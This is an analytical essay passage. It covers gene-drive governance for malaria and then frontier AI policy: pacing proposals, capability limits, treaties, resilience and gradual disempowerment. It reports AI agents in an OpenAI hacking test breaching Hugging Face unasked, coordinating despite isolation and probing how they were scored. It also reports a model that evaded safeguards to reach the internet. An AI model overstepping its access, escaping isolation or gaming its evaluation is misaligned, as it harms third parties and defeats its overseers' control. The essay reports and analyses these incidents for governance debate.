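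If *q* is the drive's share of all the copies of the gene in a population, and the copying works in a fraction *c* of cases, the share in the next generation is

*q* + *c* × *q* × (1 − *q*)

If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive does not harm them, a drive with a *c* of 0.9 that starts at a share of 0.1% passes 50% after 11 generations and 97% after 13. Thirteen mosquito generations could take about a year. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 0.1%.

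Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria in two ways. One is to reduce the number of mosquitoes by spreading a gene that makes females sterile. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London did this in laboratory cages, and the populations died out within about a dozen generations. The other is to leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to carry the parasite. This is the aim of Transmission Zero, a project whose Tanzanian scientists presented their gene-drive mosquitoes at a conference in Arusha in June, according to The Citizen's *Tanzania scientists develop gene-drive mosquito technology in major malaria breakthrough* (2026) and allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026).

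A gene drive is less global than solar geoengineering. It affects one species and perhaps its close relatives, and scientists can test it in cages and possibly on remote islands. Untreated regions can also serve as a control group for a while. But the kind of drive just described could in principle spread from a few hundred released insects to everywhere the species lives. It would also continue without further human effort, which aerosol injection requires.

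### Drives that stop by themselves

Biologists have therefore designed drives with built-in limits. In a split drive, the scissors sit on a different chromosome from the gene they help to spread. Only half of the offspring inherit the scissors, so they become rarer and the spread slows and stops. The American biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues proposed a "daisy-chain" drive, which has several links. Link C helps link B to spread, and link B helps link A, which carries the useful gene. Nothing helps C, so it dies out first, then B loses its advantage, and finally A does. Other designs spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, so a few insects that stray into the next country should not establish the drive there.

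These limits work through inheritance, so unlike most safeguards in this field, they do not depend on a government remaining competent or honest. They can still fail, because a rare mutation might join the parts of a split drive together. A drive that fades away must also be released repeatedly and in far greater numbers, which is difficult because many of the places with the most malaria are poor, remote or at war. A self-sustaining drive is attractive there because it spreads without help, but this also makes it hard to govern.

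Scientists might be able to reverse a gene drive after release by releasing a second drive that cuts and replaces the first, or mosquitoes with a protein that blocks the first drive's cutting enzyme. Both approaches have worked against drives in laboratory cages. But in mathematical models by Michael Vella and his colleagues (2017), some reversal drives did not eliminate the original, and the two persisted together, sometimes rising and falling in frequency. A second drive would also leave engineered genes in the wild, and it could not bring back anything that had died out in the meantime. Someone would have to notice the problem, build the remedy and get permission to release it while the first drive was still spreading. Reversal methods are worth developing, but it would be unwise to approve a drive on the expectation that it could be reversed.

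### Malaria deaths and the right to refuse

Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria, an international research group, hopes to begin field trials by 2030, according to SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* and a summary of it by UA.News, *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. The group had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012, but in August 2025, days after it released some modified mosquitoes, the government suspended its activities. The government later ended the project, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria said that it had always followed the country's laws.

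Those mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. The group had planned to gain experience with simpler modifications first, which is what Wildavsky or Allenby would have advised. The halt shows a weakness of this approach. People judge an early step partly by where they think it leads, so a trial that is harmless in itself may still provoke opposition to the final product. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium because he thinks fewer mosquitoes could affect the environment unpredictably.

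Conservationists are divided as well. At its congress in October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and campaign groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. It adopted a policy that calls for judging each use separately. Neither vote binds any government, but both will probably influence regulators who lack experts of their own.

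The strongest argument against a moratorium is the number of people malaria kills. UA.News cites the World Health Organization's estimate of 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, most of them in Africa. Suppose a gene drive has a 50% chance of working, and would cut deaths by a fifth if it did. Each year of delay would then cost, on average,

0.5 × 0.2 × 610,000 = 61,000 lives

Nobody knows the chance, and a drive would take time to spread, but the harm from delay would matter unless that chance were very small. Bed nets, medicines and new vaccines could save many of the same people, so part of the loss would be avoidable. Even so, the benefit of a drive is far more definite than any benefit anyone can claim for mirror bacteria.

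The ecological danger of a gene drive against the main African malaria mosquito looks limited so far. The mosquito is one of about 3,500 mosquito species, and a 2019 review of its predators and competitors found none known to depend on it. A drive that failed after some years may be a greater danger. Mosquitoes can evolve resistance if a mutation changes the DNA sequence that the drive cuts. Adults in the worst-affected regions have partial immunity because they have had malaria many times, and they would lose it during years without the disease. If malaria then returned, it could kill more of them than before. This risk resembles termination shock, and the remedy is similar. Health services would need to keep nets, medicines and vaccines available even when the drive seemed to have made them unnecessary.

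Precaution does not clearly favour refusing to use gene drives against malaria. A plausible catastrophe might justify giving up a modest benefit, but so far biologists have described serious risks without a credible path to catastrophe, while deaths from malaria are certain. The better course is probably to test self-limiting drives first, and to allow a self-sustaining one only after it has worked in confined trials and the countries it could spread to have agreed. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* likewise holds that drives could transform the fight against malaria but that countries need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

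Agreement may be harder to obtain than evidence. Ifedayo Adetifa, a former head of Nigeria's disease control agency, wants African countries to assess the evidence themselves, own the data and make the final decision. He also asks who would be liable for harm and whether anyone could stop a release. Each country could answer those questions for itself if the drive were self-limiting, but not if it were self-sustaining. Burkina Faso was able to end Target Malaria's work within its borders, but if one of its six neighbours released a self-sustaining drive, the mosquitoes would probably arrive anyway.

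## How the three positions apply to frontier AI developers

No gene-drive mosquito has left the laboratory, so governments can still refuse the first release. But frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is already widely used, and a few companies release stronger versions every few months. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field. Much of their work is on agents, AI systems that work on a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. Both use agents to help build their next models.

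Many people in the industry expect AI to reach superintelligence, or abilities far beyond those of humans, and some fear that nobody could then control it. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Fortune (2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His figure is a personal judgement with no record of similar events to support it, so a regulator acting on it faces uncertainty rather than a known risk.

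### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had asked them to. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

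The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats it as a warning to the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast is a competitor's guess, but he adds that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

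OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work after the breach. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

### Pacing the frontier

Amodei wants to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up, but not to stop it. He calls this pacing. His September essay proposed that companies give independent evaluators access, that companies and governments in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that the United States then seek an agreement with its rivals.

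He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A halt must give people something to learn, and he is probably right that a halt now would meet this condition better than one in 2023.

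Anthropic's CEO proposed five principles for legislation in a second essay on 30 November 2026. The principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out.

| Principle | What it would require | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally and release it; they disclose serious incidents | Precaution |
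| Testing and audits | Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models; officials may block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable | Precaution |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get roughly the access that employees have | Control |
| Waiting period | Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation; a regulator may extend the wait | Mostly control |
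| Standards tied to capability | Officials may stop the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security do not match its capabilities | Precaution, with control as the condition |

The second and last principles both let officials stop a model, but they place the burden of proof differently. The second requires officials to have grounds for thinking the risk is unacceptable. The last requires a company whose model has reached a certain level of capability to have matching safeguards, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. These safeguards, such as protection against theft, are means of control.

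The waiting period is a control on pace. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human involvement and each generation speeds up work on the next. If developers could not start on the next generation until the wait was over, then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (days to build + days to wait)

If a generation takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by only 12%, and a 75-day wait by 63%. But if AI systems cut the build time to 10 days, companies could produce more than 36 generations a year without a wait, about 15 with a 14-day wait and about 4 with a 75-day wait. A wait therefore matters more as development speeds up. A 75-day wait allows fewer than five generations a year, however fast building becomes.

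The formula makes the rule look somewhat more effective than it would be. A wait limits how often companies can take a step but not how large each step is, and they could keep working with older models while they wait. They could also make many small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, considers the proposed waits too short and says that progress could still accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The example supports his view, since even with a 75-day wait, cutting the building time from 120 days to 10 would more than double the number of generations a year.

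Anthropic's own commitments are milder than the law Amodei proposes. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. The company may lengthen the wait, and it can use the model for safety and security research during that time if it judges this safe. It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. These fixes are useful, but we can't tell from their number how many problems remain.

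A six-week delay is a real concession in this industry because, according to Amodei, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). But customers would hardly have noticed the slowdown, since Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

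### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposals on the same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and society could relax those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

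The limit on intelligence is a strong form of precaution. Altman and Brockman would apply it even to a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The rule about thresholds combines precaution with control by putting the burden on the developer to prove that she has control. At the first threshold, this would mean showing that people can monitor the model.

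Any such rule needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests, and has decided to publish its own progress on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/8 every time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower number is better.

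Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute if everyone uses the same text, but it has serious gaps as a measure of danger. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly after further training, or when one of them has better tools. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far a model exceeds people. In a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues, even small language models predicted the next word better than people did, though none of the models was superintelligent. OpenAI has not said what number would count as the first threshold. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman calls the limit a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

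Some of these proposals would have helped more than others with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had a clear goal for its test and presumably could have shut it down, but it lacked observation. It discovered who was behind the attack only a week after the attack ended. Embedded evaluators might have noticed beforehand that the agents were poorly isolated, but a small team could not have read 70,000 messages as the agents sent them. The waiting period would not have applied, because the agents were taking a security test rather than improving a later model. A risk assessment before internal use comes closest to addressing the problem, provided that whoever wrote it had considered hundreds of agents working together.

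Having many agents can give a company false assurance. If one agent misbehaves, the others may too, because copies of similar models can share the same fault, like the versions of a program that failed on the same test cases.

### An agreement to stop

Altman told the UN Security Council in September that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it will remain under human control, The Tribune reported in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. According to Hubinger and Pachocki, nobody can yet make that case for superintelligence. Companies keep training models because they believe the next one will still be manageable.

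People who favour precaution want governments to make that decision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher, David Abecassis et al., 2025) presents a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing anyone may use to train a model, and would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to check. People could keep using existing AI. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk.

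The treaty depends on inspecting hardware, much as nuclear inspection depends on counting uranium and plutonium. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ calculations and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days |
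| 100 | 9½ months |
| 16 | 5 years |

Inspectors could therefore ignore somebody with a dozen chips but would have to find anyone with a few hundred. This is easier than inspecting biology laboratories, because large data centres are hard to hide. OpenAI itself suggested something similar in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023): an international authority like the one for nuclear energy, tracking of computing and energy use, and perhaps a yearly cap on the growth of capability.

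The advantage could disappear as training gets cheaper. If researchers halve the computing needed for a given capability every year, something that takes 1,000 chips today will take about 31 in five years. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that new methods could undermine their proposed limits and that governments lack the political will to adopt those limits. Barnett argued in August 2026 that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI. Cheaper training is one way this could happen. Another is the entrenchment that Collingridge described, as more of the economy comes to depend on AI companies. Axios reports that Dean Ball, who heads a department at OpenAI that studies the long-term future, has described a third, "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. If any of these is likely, waiting for better evidence has less option value than it seems, because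 governments might no longer be able to act on the evidence.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until federal rules are in place. Unlike the ban, the pause at least has a stated end. A law in one country would also leave other countries free to continue.

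*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects that a halt is both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and Amodei believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed people could build AI safely. The point about authoritarian states is the argument that somebody worse will do it, and it does not apply to a halt that includes them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, therefore asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite halt that bound everyone, and why he thinks safe development is possible.

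A more substantial objection is that a halt would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a long halt whom AI could have saved. Existing AI would remain available under the treaty and would deliver some of these benefits, but nobody knows how much.

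Amodei has ranked possible international agreements by feasibility, from bans on clearly dangerous uses to joint testing and then limits on self-improvement. He considers a broad halt unlikely in the near future because governments could not easily verify it, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Governments reacted badly even to his milder plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is a first step toward communication but places no limits on AI.

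A treaty could also lead to overreach. Altman worries that people frightened of AI will decide to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", SiliconANGLE reports. Counting chips in data centres is much less intrusive than the universal surveillance Bostrom imagined. Banning research would be more intrusive than counting chips, because officials would have to watch what scientists study and publish.

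If the treaty had been in force by the end of 2025, it would probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the models involved would not have been built. But a much narrower precaution might have been enough, such as OpenAI refusing to run hacking tests until outsiders had confirmed that the agents could not get out. The breach supports the treaty more strongly as a sign of what could happen later than as a harm the treaty would have prevented. Agents cooperated on something nobody had asked them to do, which had previously been only a conjecture, but the breach did not show that such agents could cause a catastrophe.

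### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the idea of superintelligence should not guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. The last step is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so they expect society to have time to adapt.

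Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting access. They argue that as training gets cheaper, keeping powerful AI in a few hands would require ever harsher enforcement. If only a few companies had it, one failure or theft could affect everyone, and defenders outside those companies would be worse equipped. Many protections also work better outside the model. An email filter, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it. They therefore favour many overlapping defences, along with better incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty. They think nobody's estimate of the chance of extinction is reliable enough to justify drastic policies.

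Others have proposed legislation based on similar views. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) wants Congress to let companies deploy new models and learn from errors that are "small and diverse", and to stop states from using the slightest chance of disaster to justify "extreme precaution". In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, written before he joined OpenAI, Ball proposed relying on existing liability law and requiring developers to publish how they test for danger, without regulating development itself. He also proposed a three-year period in which states could not pass certain kinds of AI law. Liability would help least with the largest harms, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

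The Hugging Face breach supports the resilience view up to a point, and Wildavsky might have called it a useful trial. The victim noticed the attack and disclosed it within days, the damage was small, outsiders investigated, and both companies put more effort into security. Keeping agents isolated is also a kind of security problem that engineers know how to work on.

But the breach also exposes a gap in the argument that slow adoption gives society time to prepare, which holds only if the danger comes from adoption. These agents were in a developer's own test, so it made no difference how long hospitals or banks would take to install them. The errors were not diverse either, because hundreds of agents went wrong together. And OpenAI had another, smaller escape two months later, so it had not learned everything it needed from the first.

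How much weight this deserves depends on how large the next failures could be. If each is only slightly worse than the last, learning from them is better than freezing development. But if Amodei is right that the same behaviour in more capable agents could be catastrophic within a year, there may be too few small failures to learn from before then. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people have often predicted sudden leaps in danger that never came. Most of their policies are worth adopting in either case, but their opposition to restricting access depends on their being right about how quickly the danger will grow.

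### Handing authority to AI systems

Resilience depends on people remaining in charge and correcting what goes wrong. Some people accept a much greater loss of control. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the Axios report, which relied on unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed the report, saying that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight and that the company trains its models to preserve that oversight.

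A supporter of this view could argue that a superintelligent system would make better decisions than any government, that waiting for human approval would make those decisions worse, and that a well-aligned system would still look after people. Even if all of this were true, it would matter whether people could revoke the arrangement. If they could, it would be ordinary delegation on a large scale, but otherwise it would be about as hard to correct as any decision could be, and they would have to be right about the system's alignment the first time.

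Amodei rejected the idea the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He compared the idea to the old argument that autocrats decide faster and better than democracies. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and the same applies to government by AI. His argument does not depend on AI being dangerous, so it would apply even to well-aligned AI.

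He often supports automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but distinguishes this from having AI govern society. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* recalls that in February he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems would be "the leaders" and give orders to humans. Neither remark directly contradicts his post, since the first is about specific cases and the second is a prediction, but they suggest that automating tasks is hard to keep separate from giving AI authority.

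The agents that broke into Hugging Face would be poor candidates for any authority, since they organised themselves around a goal that nobody had given them. People who expect a safe transfer of authority are thinking of later, better systems, but they would still need a way to recognise such a system. According to Pachocki, nobody can yet monitor even current models well enough.

### Losing control without a failure

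People might also give up control without ever deciding to. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI systems will become better or cheaper in more and more of these roles, and competition will punish organisations that keep using people.
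3. As organisations need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and strikes, purchases and votes will carry less weight.
4. Lost influence in one area will weaken people in others, because those who control the economy can also shape politics and culture.
5. People could therefore lose control permanently without any AI system rebelling and without anyone making one identifiable mistake.

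Ball describes the economic part of this in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture in which he speaks for himself. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can, even people using AI. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. Once every company does the same, the market may come to serve machines at least as much as people.

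This is a problem for both ways of accepting limits. Resilience depends on noticing and repairing failures, but here every step could look like a success. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government doesn't help much either, because enough automated tasks may add up to control of the economy. According to his own company's stock market filing, its AI model, Claude, already wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Embedded evaluators would not catch the problem, since they examine models and company practices, not who holds power in society.

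The second and third steps are the most open to doubt. People may prefer human teachers, judges or carers even when machines do the job well. Retired people have influence without working because they own property and can vote, and a government could tax AI companies to support everyone else. But those protections last only if institutions keep enforcing them. Countries that live on oil revenue give mixed evidence. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give their views little weight, while Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer relies on its citizens' taxes, even though that reliance helped create them, at least when the institutions are built first.

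A precautionary regulator would also struggle with this danger, because there might never be a threshold at which to say no. Governments could instead track how much they and the largest companies still depend on people, and reserve some decisions for humans by law. OpenAI says it wants power "broadly distributed" so that more people can help build resilience, but it still has a commercial reason to automate as much as its customers will pay for.

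### Whether to believe the companies

Most proposals for controlling frontier AI developers come from the developers themselves. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was spreading fear to get rules that would favour it over its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that the company's leaders sincerely believe what they say. He is probably right, since many of its employees have said the same even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation. But its leaders could be sincere and still prefer rules that favour Anthropic.

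The content of the rules is better evidence than the motives of those who propose them. Amodei's five principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would burden Anthropic heavily and newcomers little, which counts against Sacks's charge. A more specific worry is that leading companies might choose the metric, as OpenAI does when it recommends perplexity.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft in October. He says the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now writes that federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that he will make getting his principles passed into law one of his top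 priorities.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies largely wrote the thresholds that are supposed to stop dangerous releases. It calls for governments, academics and the public to help decide what is safe enough. Governments are not well equipped for this yet. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about an Anthropic model, it took them to the Treasury Secretary, who happened to know about the model already. Axios suggests a new agency with its own experts, which could use the companies' tests without depending on them.

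Embedded evaluators are a partial remedy. Anthropic gave METR access in October, and METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. METR published this inconvenient result within weeks. Mowshowitz says, however, that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that any rules for risk reports could stop an unwilling company from complying only on paper. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that nobody can reliably tell from tests what a model will later do, so official approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to using tests as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using them to find faults, since a failed test is still a good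 reason to stop.

Voluntary commitments are fragile, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows. Under the policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new version therefore excludes close races, where the original promise would have mattered most.

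Defenders can reply that a company should not keep a rule that no longer makes sense. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that early safety commitments were like the first version of a product, which companies would have to revise as they learned more. He preferred making rough commitments now to waiting for a mature science of AI risk, which could take decades. He later joined Anthropic. His argument justifies changing a promise in light of new evidence about safety, but it gives less support for changing one because competitors are close behind, which Anthropic could have foreseen when it made the promise.

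Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence on the other side, because the company accepted it after dropping the pledge and when no security incident had forced it to. OpenAI also accepted what it calls a real competitive cost when it paused in September. It complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. A binding law would solve that problem for both companies, at least within one country. To find out how much they want one, Bullock proposes that somebody write the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.
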